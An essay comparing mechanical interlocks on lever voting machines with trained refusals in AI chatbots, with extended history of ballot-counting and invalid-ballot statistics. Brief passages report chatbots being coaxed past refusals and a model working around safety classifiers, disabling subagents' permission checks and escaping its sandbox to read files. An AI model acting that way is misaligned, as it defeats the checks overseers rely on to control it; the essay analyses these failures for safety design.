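# Interlocks that make invalid ballots impossible, and whether structural constraints can replace trained refusals in AI systems

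## What an interlock does and what a trained refusal does

An interlock is a mechanism in which one setting blocks another, so that nobody can make a forbidden combination. Factories use interlocks to keep a machine from running while its guard is open. By the 1960s Americans cast well over half of their votes on lever machines, according to the US Federal Election Commission's *Mechanical Lever Machines*. Interlocks inside these machines stopped voters from choosing more candidates than a contest allowed. Once a voter had pulled one lever for sheriff, a second would not move, whatever the voter intended.

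Developers of AI chatbots mostly use another method, which is to train the model to habitually decline certain requests. A trained refusal can be dependable and still fail. IBTimes UK reported in *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) that the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested four leading chatbots with hypothetical attacks. The chatbots refused at first but then supplied information.

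Could something like the lever machine's interlock replace the refusal? Answering that requires some terms from election offices and machine learning.

### How a ballot goes wrong

An overvote occurs when a voter marks more choices in a contest than the rules allow, which voids the vote in that contest. An undervote occurs when a voter marks fewer choices than the rules allow, including none. In the *Election Terminology Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each unused vote counts as one undervote, so a voter who leaves a vote-for-two contest blank adds two. Only an overvote breaks the rules, because under what NIST calls N-of-M voting, a voter may cast up to N votes across M options, with at most one vote per option, and need not use all N.

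In the broad sense, a "spoiled ballot" is one that officials cannot count, in whole or in part, because of how the voter marked it. American election offices often use the term more narrowly. In the Virginia Department of Elections' *Definitions v3*, it is a ballot that the voter hands back in exchange for a new one, and NIST likewise reserves the term for a ballot that never goes into the count. The broad meaning is the useful one for comparing machines, since a voter who exchanges a ballot for a new one doesn't lose a vote.

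The residual vote is the share of ballots cast that record no valid vote in a contest, whatever the cause. Election Data Services' *2004 Election Day Survey Report* (2005) calculates it by subtracting the votes for all candidates in the contest from the number of ballots counted. Suppose 1,000 people vote and the candidates for sheriff receive 970 votes. The residual vote is 30 ballots, or 3%. The subtraction is this simple only when each voter has one vote to give. Perhaps 22 of the 30 voters skipped the contest and eight marked two names. An interlock would prevent the eight overvotes but not the 22 blanks. So a high residual vote on a lever machine does not show that its interlock failed, and we can't tell from the figure alone whether voters didn't care about the sheriff's race or couldn't work the levers.

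### What a language model can output

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its fixed vocabulary, given the text so far. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) gives the example of computing the probability that the next word after "a man is walking his ..." is "dog". The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

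In machine learning, the action space is the set of everything a device, agent or model can do or output at a given step. For a language model, that set is its vocabulary, and over a whole answer it is every string of tokens the system has room for. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> different strings of just ten tokens. The policy is the learned rule by which an AI system assigns probabilities to its possible actions or outputs. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, but leaves the vocabulary unchanged.

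The last step in computing the probabilities matters most here. The model first produces a raw score $z_k$ for each token $k$, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three ways to begin a reply to a harmful request: "Sorry" with a score of 4, "That" with 2 and "Sure" with −6. The formula gives them probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.004%. Further training might lower the score for "Sure" to −10 or −20, which would shrink its probability by a large factor but never to zero, because $e$ raised to any finite power is positive. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls this a dense distribution, one that gives every word in the vocabulary some probability.

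The same holds for whole strings, so leaving a kind of string out of the training data does not make it impossible to output. A standard tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way, so training never includes the other cuts that would spell out the same letters. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model still gives each of these other cuts a probability above zero, though typically a small one.

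In practice, some tokens do get a probability of exactly zero. The computer's arithmetic may round a tiny probability down to zero, and many systems discard the least likely tokens just before sampling. But this filter removes any token that is unlikely enough in the context, even a harmless one, and keeps a forbidden token if clever wording has made it likely.

### The formal difference

Let A be the set of patterns a voter can enter on a device, and V the subset that the rules allow. On a paper ballot with five candidates for sheriff, a voter can mark or leave blank each of five boxes, so A has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 patterns. V has six, the blank contest and the five single marks. The other 26 are overvotes. A working interlock on a lever machine makes those 26 impossible to enter, so A equals V.

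Training a model to refuse doesn't change A. It lowers the total probability that the policy puts on outputs outside V. If training goes well, that total is very small, but it depends on the context, much of which is controlled by whoever writes the prompt. The chance of getting such an output also grows with repeated attempts. If a model complies with a request once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent, someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With an interlock, pulling a locked lever a thousand times works no better than pulling it once, as long as the lock holds.

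Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this element of chance by giving four small open models 876 plainly worded harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature sets how random the replies are). Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs. One request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones.

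Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The models were least consistent where the rule was least clear. These rates can't be assumed to hold for the leading systems of 2026, because the models tested had only 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the flips also came from the labelling, as two judge models disagreed on 11% of replies.

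Setting the temperature to zero makes the system always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness. In Larsen's tests, the outcome still flipped for 5 to 12% of requests, which he attributed to hardware arithmetic and inconsistent labels. Even perfect repeatability would not make the refusal an interlock, because a different prompt could make a different token the most likely.

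### Make illegal states unrepresentable

Programmers have a maxim for making A equal V, "Make illegal states unrepresentable." It is one of the lessons listed in *Effective ML*, a 2010 post from the trading firm Jane Street about guest lectures that Yaron Minsky, one of its programmers, had given to students.

In *OCaml for the Masses*, Minsky describes a program, written in the programming language OCaml, that keeps a record of a network connection. The connection is either connecting, connected or disconnected. The obvious design is one record with a field for the state and five optional fields: the time the attempt began, the session's identifier, the time of disconnection, and the time and number of the last "ping", a signal that checks whether the line is alive. Each optional field can be full or empty, so the record allows 3 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 96 combinations. Only four make sense. A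 connecting record should have only a start time, a disconnected one only a time of disconnection, and a connected one only a session identifier, with either both ping fields or neither. Under this design, programmers have to prevent the other 92, such as a disconnected record that still has a session identifier, through care and testing.

Minsky's rewrite gives each state its own record, with only the fields that belong to it, and joins the two ping fields into one optional pair. The type can then represent only the four sensible combinations. The compiler checks the code before it runs and rejects any line that would build something else.

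The more common practice is to let bad data exist and look for it afterwards. *Constructive vs Predicative Data* gives the example of a user's record with a set of favourite people and a set of blocked people, which should not overlap. A validation rule can detect an overlap, but the record can still hold one. Similarly, a voter can mark two names for sheriff on a paper ballot, and someone has to find the overvote later. Some polling places have scanners that catch it while the voter is still there to correct it, a feature that NIST calls second chance voting. The check is useful, but it doesn't make A smaller, because the voter can still choose to cast the faulty ballot.

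### Where a rule acts and how it judges

People discussing AI safeguards often confuse whether a rule acts inside or outside the model with whether it depends on an action's form or its meaning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the "where" question with two products that have identical weights. Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users of Mythos 5.1 get more permissive safeguards. Any difference in what the two will do for the same user therefore comes from outside the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It likewise treats refusals by the API, the provider's interface to the model, separately from refusals by the model itself.

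Being outside does not make a safeguard an interlock. Fable 5.1's safeguards include classifiers, learned systems that sort exchanges into acceptable and unacceptable, and Anthropic expects them to go on blocking some benign requests. They judge meaning, and like any learned judgement theirs has an error rate. The two questions give four combinations:

| | Judges by form | Judges by learned sense of meaning |
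|---|---|---|
| **Outside the policy** | The lever machine's interlock; a fixed list of permitted moves | An output filter, usually a classifier that reads the model's output and can stop it |
| **Inside the policy** | A trained habit of answering in a certain format | A trained refusal |

A structural constraint is a limit enforced outside the learned policy that makes some actions unavailable to the system. The lever machine's interlock is a clear example. An output filter can block one answer but let through the same content in different words, so what it blocks depends on how well its classifier recognizes that content.

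Companies that deploy a chatbot often put safety rules in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic found that such instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. These rules belong with trained refusals because they work only by changing how likely the model is to give each response. They are easy to mistake for interlocks because they come from outside the model.

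### What an interlock needs

An interlock works only if the form of an action shows whether it is valid. Two levers down for sheriff make an overvote, regardless of who the voter is or what she intended. The rewritten connection record meets this condition only in part. Its type guarantees that a closed connection has a time of disconnection, but not that the time is correct. Minsky describes OCaml's type system in general as "helpless against many bugs". Free text falls further short of the condition, because the same paragraph about a poison can help a toxicologist or a murderer.

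An interlock also requires someone to specify the valid actions in advance. For a ballot the law does this, though which actions are valid depends on the voting system. Under approval voting a voter may select any number of candidates, so a vote-for-one interlock would block valid ballots. Software designers disagree about how often they can meet this condition. *'Make invalid states unrepresentable' considered harmful* (2025) takes up the argument that code should be more flexible than the designer's model of the subject, because a real case will eventually break the constraints. Trained refusal has an advantage here because the model can respond, well or badly, to a request that nobody foresaw, while an interlock can only apply the list it has.

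Finally, every route to the effect has to pass through the mechanism. In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, Minsky (2026) argues that types can eliminate a whole class of errors, while tests only sample it. He adds in a footnote that OCaml has escape hatches, such as the function Obj.magic, that let a programmer work around the types. His remedy is to track them and ban them in most of the code, which brings the guarantee close to universal.

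AI agents, models that act through software tools, make this condition harder to meet because the system under constraint can itself look for another route. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the checks that run before an action goes ahead. Even more rarely, the model launched subagents, helpers that take on part of a task, with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the aim each time was to finish the user's task. In a separate test, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The rule that the model could read only the files inside the sandbox was about as simple as the rule for sheriff, but it failed because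 there was a way around the mechanism that enforced it.

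## The vote-for-one interlock and the votes New York City still lost

In 1875 Henry Spratt of Blackheath, England, took out an American patent, *Improvement in voting apparatus* (Google Patents), on a voting machine with one knob for each candidate. Small sliding doors covered the knobs, stacked in a frame with room for exactly one more door. To reach a knob, the voter raised the door in front of it. This pushed up every door above it and filled the spare room, so the other knobs stayed covered.

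The doors limited only what a voter could reach at one moment, so Spratt added locks to stop him from pulling the knobs one after another. Pulling one knob dropped a bar that held the rest until the first sprang back. Each pull also advanced a ratchet, and when the ratchet reached the number of votes allowed, another bar locked every knob until the voter left through a turnstile. A bell rang, and a numbered wheel inside the booth turned to show how many votes he had given. Spratt wrote that the turnstile would "gently eject" a voter who lingered after that.

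An attendant could change the number of votes allowed by moving a stud. But the ratchet counted pulls regardless of which knob they came from, and Spratt described nothing to stop a voter with three votes from giving all three to one candidate. Cumulative voting allows this, but in an ordinary contest for three seats the machine would have accepted a forbidden ballot.

In *Early Requirements for Mechanical Voting Systems* (2009), Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, lists a simpler device from 1878. Its inventor, Roney, had the voter turn a knob to select a candidate. The knob has no position that would express an overvote, so nothing has to block one, much as Minsky's rewritten record had no way to hold a nonsensical connection. Because it can point at only one name at a time, a single knob doesn't work where voters may choose three people out of five. American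 ballots had many such contests. Jones shows one ballot from 1839 with nine races, three of them for offices with several seats.

### Wedges and spacers

In 1881, Anthony Beranek of Chicago designed a voting machine with a separate row of knobs for each office. His patent, *Voting apparatus*, describes a rod under each knob, with a bevelled head at its lower end, and a line of blocks beneath each row of rods that could slide along a shaft. When a voter pressed a knob, the head of its rod went down between two blocks and forced them apart, which Jones describes as driving a wedge between spacers. The blocks were then packed too tightly for another head to get in.

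Beranek connected the mechanism to the door of the booth. While the door stood open, levers swung under the rods and held every knob up. When the voter opened the door to leave, the machine released the knobs he had pressed so the next person could vote.

Sylvanus Davis of Rochester, New York, patented a simpler interlock in 1894. (Jones's slides misattribute the patent, number 526,668, to Spratt.) In the specification on Google Patents, each candidate had a push-button that raised a pointed rod into a case of loose rollers, and the case had room for only one rod. Davis also gave each party a lever that pushed in the buttons of all its candidates at once. This straight-party lever needed no interlock of its own, because it filled the roller case for every office and so locked out the other parties' candidates.

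Davis had to allow for voters who wanted somebody not on the ballot. They wrote a name on a slip, put the slip in a metal holder and pushed the holder into a slot for that office. The holder raised a rod into the same rollers as the buttons, so a voter could use the slot or a button but not both. The interlock could therefore treat the slip as one vote without reading it. If a voter had written two names or abuse on the slip, a clerk would have to deal with it afterwards.

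For offices with several seats, such as constables, Davis built a longer case with room for five rods. Alfred Gillespie made the number adjustable, in a patent that Jones dates to 1899. An election office could then use the same row of levers for a one-seat contest one year and a three-seat contest the next. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Gillespie's lever machine drew on earlier patents by Jacob Myers, another inventor from Rochester.

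### Room for one wedge

The rule "vote for one" comes down to a length. Suppose the spacers in a channel have a combined length $S$, each wedge is $w$ wide, and the channel is $L$ long. Then $k$ wedges fit only if $S + kw \le L$, and the greatest number of levers that can be down together is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{L - S}{w} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The difference $L - S$ is the free play, the room left over when the spacers are pushed together.

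Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a row has five levers and six spacers, and that the spacers are 20 millimetres long, for a total of 120. The channel is 126 millimetres long, which leaves 6 millimetres of free play. Each wedge is 5 millimetres wide, so after the first one enters, only 1 millimetre is left and a second cannot fit. This is true whichever levers the voter tries, because the spacers slide and the whole row shares the same free play. If the custodian moves the stop to make the channel 136 millimetres long, the free play is 16 millimetres, enough for three wedges but not four.

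A channel with five levers set to vote-for-one allows only the six valid patterns out of the 32 counted earlier. If it is set to vote-for-up-to-three, it allows 26 patterns: one blank, five singles, ten pairs and ten triples. The other six patterns, with four or five levers down, remain impossible. No setting can rule out the blank, because a row with no wedges in it always fits.

The spare millimetre in the example lets the parts move, but the rule holds only if it stays small. If wear or a badly placed stop increased the free play from 6 millimetres to 10, a second wedge would fit and the machine would accept every pair.

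Gillespie described the same principle in a later patent, *Interlocking mechanism* (1907), on Google Patents. A pin fixed the stop at the end of each row so that the blocks could move only the width of one wedge. For an office whose candidates filled several rows, he removed the pins and joined the stops with a chain. Four rows joined this way shared four wedge-widths of room. When a voter pressed a second button in the top row, its blocks pushed the stop outward, and the chain drew in the stops of the other three. After four votes in the top row, nothing in the other rows could move. Pressing one button in each row also used up all the room.

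The channel limits how many levers can be down, regardless of which candidates they are for, so any other kind of rule needed extra machinery. In Illinois, each voter had three votes for the state legislature and could give all three to one candidate, one and a half to each of two, or one to each of three. Officials read the law as forbidding any other division, such as two and one. *Voting-machine*, a patent filed in 1907 and available on Google Patents, describes a machine designed for this rule. Its interlock limited the voter to three keys, as in an ordinary three-seat contest, but the number of keys used determined how far each candidate's counter moved. With one key, the operating shaft made a full turn and advanced the counter six steps. With two keys, each counter got half a turn and advanced three steps, and with three keys, each got a third of a turn and advanced two. Each step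 was worth half a vote, and the voter had no way to enter a split of two and one.

### What the lock rested on

Twenty-four states had passed laws permitting voting machines by 1929. Joseph Harris, a political scientist who later invented the Votomatic punched-card system, reviewed the machines' use in the Brookings Institution's *Voting Machines* (1934). All of these laws required an interlock that prevented anyone from voting for more candidates than the office allowed. They left setting the limit to a custodian, who before each election reset the counters to zero, inserted the labels with the candidates' names and adjusted each contest to the right number of votes.

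A slip at that stage changed the rule for everyone who used the machine. If the custodian set a vote-for-one contest with five candidates to three, the machine would accept 20 patterns of overvote. If he set a vote-for-three contest to one, it would block 20 valid patterns, and a voter who met a locked lever would have had little reason to think anything was wrong. The laws prescribed in detail how to set the machines and usually required the office to invite party watchers, but Harris found that offices did not usually follow the procedure. He estimated that two men could set ten to twenty machines in a day. At that rate, one pair would have needed about 170 to 340 days to set the 3,413 machines New York City had in 1929. Jones, in *Lever Voting Machines*, counts several hundred registers and thousands of moving parts in each machine, and notes that only the service technicians ever saw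 inside.

The interlock also reset every time a voter opened the curtain, so it limited votes per visit to the booth, not per person. The precinct officer had to raise a release knob before the next voter could close the curtain and unlock the levers. Harris reported that officers in many precincts tied the knob up so that nobody had to stand beside the machine. He thought the knob did little to prevent improper voting and that manufacturers should leave it off.

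To make an interlock reliable, designers also had to anticipate how hard voters might pull. A straight-party lever gave the voter far more leverage than a single key. William Lausterer of Jamestown, New York, worried that a voter who had already chosen candidates from different parties could pull a party lever and force the interlock by putting all that leverage on one locked key. His patent *Party-lever lockout for voting-machines* (filed in 1913, on Google Patents) added a second set of wedges and rollers that locked all the party levers once a voter had moved individual keys in two party rows.

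Finally, the whole ballot had to fit on the machine. Portland, Oregon, bought some ninety machines that were too small for its 1928 ballot, and every Republican had to vote twice on the same machine, once on each part of it. The lines grew so long that the city gave up the machines. Chicago's ballot, which included the Illinois legislature, required a machine so large that it worked only when it stood almost perfectly level. Milwaukee stopped using its machines in about 1912, when Wisconsin adopted a ranked ballot that took up too much space on them.

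### Changing one's mind

On the machines of Spratt, Beranek and Davis, the voter moved the counter by hand. In Davis's design a partial push sprang back, so the voter knew he had not voted, and a full push latched in place until he left. This made it clear when the vote counted, but a voter who pressed the wrong button could not correct it. Rochester had this problem in 1896, when it became the first large city to try voting machines. It used Myers's machine, which did not let voters correct mistakes, and Harris recorded that this "gave rise to some trouble." Two years later the city tried a different make, the U.S. Standard, and kept it.

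Later designs separated choosing from counting. The keys on the Illinois machine moved freely in both directions, and pressing one only brought a gear into line with its counter, which a separate mechanism turned later. The familiar lever machine worked in a similar way. Closing the curtain readied the mechanism, but pulling a lever did not record a vote. When the voter opened the curtain, the machine advanced the counters for whichever levers were down and returned the levers to their places. Until then she could change any of her choices, but if she pushed all the levers back up before opening the curtain, she cast no vote.

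Judge Horatio Rogers had already raised a related objection in his 1897 dissent in *In re Voting Machine*. In a passage Jones quotes at length, he wrote that a voter using the machine before the court had "no knowledge through his senses that he has accomplished a result." Rogers thought a voter needed some evidence that he had cast an effective vote, and for whom. The most anyone could tell him about this machine was that he had voted if the machine had worked as intended.

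Spratt's bell and numbered wheel would have met only part of this objection, since they told the voter that a vote had been recorded but not for whom. Jones describes two patents that came closer. Iles's 1893 patent was for a machine that gave the voter a punched card to check and put in a ballot box, and Gray's 1899 patent was for one that counted the votes and also punched a paper record. Nobody used either idea until others rediscovered it many decades later. The laws may be one reason. Harris found them practically identical from state to state and concluded that the manufacturers had instigated them. Manufacturers had good reason to ask for rules that their machines already satisfied, like the ban on overvotes, but little reason to ask for a paper record.

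The laws also required machines to keep people from voting on anything for which they were not qualified. Before 1920, this restriction applied to women in many places. Kansas let them vote in municipal elections from 1887, and New York let them vote on local taxes from 1901. In 1910, Lenna Winslow patented a machine for such places that he described as "automatically set to restrict certain classes of voters" as they came in. According to *Voting Machine Patent* on DocsTeach, a teaching site for US National Archives records, the booth had a turnstile with a side marked "Ladies". Entering by that side hid the items women could not vote on.

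As in the sheriff's race, Winslow removed the forbidden choices before the voter could make them. A woman with a paper ballot could at least have marked it in defiance and made an official throw the vote out, but Winslow's booth gave her no way to do this. An interlock enforces an unjust rule as reliably as a just one, and it meets less resistance than a clerk would.

### New York City in 1925 and 1929

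Supporters claimed that voting machines would end spoiled ballots. The machines did prevent overvotes, and they left no paper on which a voter could make a stray mark or erasure. Harris wanted to know how many votes the machines lost in other ways, and he found his best evidence in the annual reports of New York City's Board of Elections. The city voted for the same offices in 1925, when all but 55 of its 3,073 precincts used paper ballots, and in 1929, when it used machines throughout.

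Harris compared the blank and void votes on paper with the votes the machines did not record. He considered only offices with a single vacancy, so each voter had one vote to cast or lose.

| Office | 1925, paper: blank or void | 1929, machines: unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 21,893 (1.9%) | 34,541 (2.3%) |
| Comptroller | 42,097 (3.6%) | 87,530 (6.0%) |
| President, Board of Aldermen | 40,971 (3.5%) | 89,131 (6.1%) |
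| County judge, Bronx | 8,855 (4.7%) | 25,478 (9.7%) |
| Sheriff, New York County | 16,267 (4.5%) | 29,462 (7.9%) |
| Sheriff, Bronx | 9,650 (5.2%) | 24,149 (9.2%) |
| Sheriff, Kings County | 10,225 (4.7% as printed) | 38,982 (7.7%) |

The share of lost votes went up in every contest. It rose by less than half a percentage point for mayor but roughly doubled for county judge in the Bronx. The machines would have recorded about 34,000 more votes for comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, if they had lost votes at the same rate as paper ballots did in 1925.

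The 4.7% given for Kings County does not match the counts beside it, because 10,225 lost votes out of 408,949 is 2.5%. A count of 19,225 would give 4.7%, so the printed count may have one wrong digit. The machines did worse than paper there on either figure.

The paper column mixes overvotes, other spoiled votes and blanks, and nobody can now separate them. The machine column should contain no overvotes, assuming the custodians set the limits correctly. So the interlock removed overvotes, but the total number of lost votes still rose.

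Harris's explanation came from people who knew the machines. They told him that uninformed voters pulled down the levers they wanted and then put them back up before leaving, without realizing that this cancelled their votes. He did not measure how often this happened, but it is plausible, because someone who had never used such a machine might think that pulling the lever cast the vote and that it was polite to put it back afterwards. The machines needed explaining even after years of use. When Harris visited Indianapolis in 1929, the city had used them for 25 years, and the newspapers still printed lengthy instructions before an election and listed eleven places where people could practise.

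He also gave a reason to distrust his own figures. The 1929 totals relied on each machine's public counter, which went up by one whenever someone worked the curtain. Officers sometimes moved the curtain lever back and forth while teaching a voter, which would add an extra voter with no votes to the count.

False turns could account for the whole gap in the race for mayor, but not in the races below it. Each one would add an unrecorded vote to every office on the machine. About 7,100 of them, or two per machine across the city, would be enough to close the gap for mayor, and that many is quite plausible on a day spent teaching people to use unfamiliar equipment. Closing the gap for comptroller would take about 35,700. There cannot have been that many, because each would also have left an unrecorded vote for mayor, and there were only 34,541 of those. Even 34,541 false turns would be possible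 only if every real voter in the city had successfully voted for mayor.

Similar reasoning counts against the lever explanation, at least as the main one. Anyone who put up all the levers lost every vote, including the one for mayor. Yet at least 53,000 people, 3.6% of the total, had a vote recorded for mayor but none for comptroller, compared with 1.7% on paper ballots. Some of them may have put up only the comptroller lever, but it seems likelier that most never pulled it.

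Elsewhere in the chapter, Harris described why they might not have. A machine could generally take only 30 to 60 voters an hour, while a precinct with paper ballots could set up ten or twenty booths. In Seattle's 1932 election, people waited one to two hours in every precinct. Harris wrote that voters with a queue behind them were under pressure to hurry, and he thought this led some to vote a straight ticket or "only upon the principal offices". The congestion arose because the machines were too expensive to buy in quantity, not because of the wedges.

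Harris called his figures "not entirely conclusive". They cover one city and two elections, and the second had different candidates and a quarter more voters. The machines also kept no ballots, so after the polls closed, no one could tell whether a missing vote came from a skipped contest, a lever put back up or a counter that failed to turn.

### The later studies

The disputed presidential election of 2000, in which Florida's punched cards became notorious, gave researchers a reason to compare voting equipment across much of the country. *Voting: What Is, What Could Be* (2001), by the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project, reported average residual votes for 1988 to 2000. In races for president, lever machines had a residual vote of 1.5%, slightly lower than the 1.8% for hand-counted paper. In races for governor and the Senate, the rates were 7.6% for lever machines and 3.3% for paper.

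This looks much like New York in 1929. The machines lost about as few votes as paper at the top of the ballot and more than twice as many further down. Since a lever machine prevents overvotes, nearly all of its 7.6% loss must have come from contests where no lever was down when the curtain opened. Failed counters and uncounted write-ins would account for the rest.

These averages can mislead, because the places that bought lever machines differed from the places that kept paper. In *Residual Votes Attributable to Technology* (2005), Stephen Ansolabehere and Charles Stewart addressed this by following hundreds of counties over the same years with a fixed-effects regression, which compares each county with itself at other times. This removes the influence of whatever stays constant about a county, such as its habits or its voters' schooling, and leaves mostly the effect of changing the equipment.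 Harris had done a rough version of this with one city.

Traditional paper performed best for president, followed by optically scanned ballots, lever machines, electronic machines and punched cards. In races for governor and the Senate, lever machines and punched cards did significantly worse than the other three. Lever machines did poorly even though they were the only mechanical system of the five that made overvotes impossible. The result also makes it hard to blame New York's losses on inexperience, because by 1988 some places had used lever machines for most of a century.

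Both studies used vote totals, which cannot show why a contest was left blank. But changing a county's voting equipment does not make its voters care less about the Senate, so at least part of the difference must come from people who would have voted in the Senate contest on a paper ballot.

### Warning instead of locking

Congress took another approach in the Help America Vote Act of 2002. If a voter selects too many candidates for an office, the voting system must notify the voter, explain what will happen to the vote if the ballot is cast unchanged, and offer a chance to correct the ballot. Polling-place scanners do this by returning the ballot. The Act also gave states money to replace their lever and punched-card machines. In 2010, New York became the last state to give up lever machines.

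A warning protects against overvotes less well than an interlock does. The voter can ignore it, misunderstand it, or be too embarrassed to ask for a new ballot with people waiting behind. It also works only if the voter is present when the ballot is scanned, which mail voters are not. The Act lets jurisdictions that use paper ballots or count them centrally rely on instructions and voter education instead of a warning. An interlock prevents overvotes by everyone who votes on the machine, but lever machines could do nothing for mail voters, who used ordinary paper ballots.

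The Caltech/MIT averages do not show which approach saves more votes. Optically scanned ballots matched lever machines at 1.5% for president and did much better for governor and the Senate, at 3.5% against 7.6%. But the figures for scanned ballots combine scanners that returned faulty ballots to the voter with central scanners that failed to count them. Scanned ballots also have the ordinary advantages of paper, such as letting many people vote at once and keeping each mark where the voter put it.

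A warning can, however, help with blank contests. An interlock could not help the 22 voters in the earlier example who chose nobody for sheriff, and a machine that kept the curtain closed until they voted would have broken the rules. If officials turn the setting on, which the Act does not require, a scanner returns any ballot with an empty contest and lets the voter fill it in or cast it as it is. This delays voters who meant to skip the contest by a few seconds, but it gives those who overlooked it a chance to vote.

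## IBM's ranking dials for preferential ballots

A vote-for-one interlock only has to limit the number of candidates a voter marks. On a ranked ballot, the voter puts candidates in order, and the order can be invalid even when the number of marks is right.

About two dozen American cities once elected their councils by the single transferable vote, a ranked method that supporters also called the Hare system or proportional representation. Voters in a large district choose several members at once, and each ballot counts first for the voter's top choice. If that candidate is eliminated for having too few votes, or already has enough to win a seat, officials can transfer the ballot to the voter's next choice, but only if the ballot shows one. Cincinnati's first such election, in 1925, took more than thirty rounds of counting.

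A valid ranking has one candidate at rank 1, one at rank 2 and so on, with no name appearing twice. In the American elections, voters could stop after any number of names. A voter can break these rules by repeating a rank (two first choices), skipping a rank (a first and a third choice but no second) or repeating a candidate (Smith as both first and second choice).

Some of these mistakes are worse than others. If Smith appears twice, an official can ignore the second mention and still know what the voter wanted. A missing second choice is a little worse, because the voter may have misplaced a number, but the official can move the third choice up. If the voter marks two first choices, nobody can tell which candidate the voter preferred.

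A ballot's layout affects which mistakes are easy to make. In Cincinnati, voters wrote a number in the box beside each name, so they could easily give two candidates the same number, but it was hard to give one candidate two numbers. If voters instead wrote a name in a box for each rank, they could easily enter the same candidate twice but would find it hard to put two people in first place.

### The ballots that officials threw out

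Rodney Mott, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, collected the scattered records of these mistakes in *Invalid Ballots Under the Hare System of Proportional Representation* (1926). The paper covered 19 elections in seven American cities and a larger number in Canada. Officials had rejected 42,010 of 756,806 ballots, or 5.6%. The American rate was 6.3% and the Canadian 4.7%.

Rejection rates varied widely. Boulder, Colorado, rejected between 18 and 24% of its ballots in four of five elections, and its rate was about the same in 1925 as in 1917. The rate in Ashtabula, Ohio, was 10.8% in 1915 and 3.0% in 1921, but rose to 13.5% in between. In 1920 Winnipeg rejected 1.7% of ranked ballots in the provincial election and 7.0% in the municipal one. The city's voters can't have been four times as able to rank candidates in one election as in the other, so the difference probably came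 partly from the rules, the officials or who turned out.

For much the same reason, Mott warned against comparing cities. Literacy, publicity, local law and the strictness of the election board all affected the rate. He also thought it unfair to compare a city's figures before and after it adopted the system, because cities usually had trained staff count ranked ballots centrally, and they would catch faulty ballots that a tired precinct officer might have let through.

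His best evidence came from Cincinnati, where the election board recorded why it rejected each ballot. It rejected 4,361 of 124,091 ballots, or 3.5%, including blank ones.

| Reason for rejection | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Two or more crosses | 1,941 |
| Two or more figure 1s | 574 |
| A cross by one name and a 1 by another | 280 |
| Numbers, but no 1 | 266 |
| Ink, or the wrong kind of pencil | 219 |
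| Other faults | 187 |
| Blank | 894 |

The board accepted a lone cross as a first choice. The first three rows therefore all show the same mistake, a repeated first rank. They make up 2,795 ballots, or 64% of the total. Many of these voters had probably kept to an old habit. They received six other ballots that day, all to be marked with crosses. Some people underlined nine names, the number of seats on the council.

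Handwriting also caused trouble. Nearly a quarter of Cincinnati's people were born in Germany or had German parents, and a German 1 has a hook that makes it look like a 7. The board noticed this only after ruling on some eight hundred ballots. One voter had numbered the paragraphs of the instructions. Another had written 7, 10, 13 and 19 beside the names in those positions, apparently having counted down the list to find his favourites.

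George Hallett, who campaigned for the system for decades, thought such confusion was rare and wrote in *Proportional Representation* (1940) that voting was "as simple as 1, 2, 3". Cincinnati's record mostly supports him. Mott estimated that fewer than one ballot in forty there was faulty because the voter had misunderstood the method, but the city had prepared for more than a year with public demonstrations and lessons in the schools. Boulder's record is harder to reconcile with Hallett's claim.

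Two Cincinnati voters numbered their ballots straight down the page from 1 to 39. The law required officials to count both ballots, though Mott thought they obviously did not represent a rational choice. A device that checks only the form of a ranking would also accept them.

### Why lever machines did not serve

To take a full ranking, a lever machine would need a lever for every candidate at every rank. For the 39 names those two voters numbered, one contest would need 1,521 levers. Each lever would also need to drive a wedge into two channels, one to block other candidates from that rank and one to block that candidate from other ranks.

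Even a machine of that size could not have produced the result, because its counters keep totals and not ballots. Suppose ten people rank Adams, Baker and Clark for a single seat, and compare two ways they might vote:

| Ranking | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Clark | 2 | 0 |
| Adams, Clark, Baker | 2 | 4 |
| Baker, Adams, Clark | 0 | 2 |
| Baker, Clark, Adams | 4 | 2 |
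| Clark, Adams, Baker | 2 | 0 |
| Clark, Baker, Adams | 0 | 2 |

The nine counters would read the same in both cases. Adams and Baker each have four first choices, two second choices and four third choices, while Clark has two, six and two. Clark drops out first. His two ballots go to Adams in the first case and to Baker in the second, and whoever receives them wins by six to four. Because the same totals can produce different winners, a machine for this method has to keep each voter's choices together.

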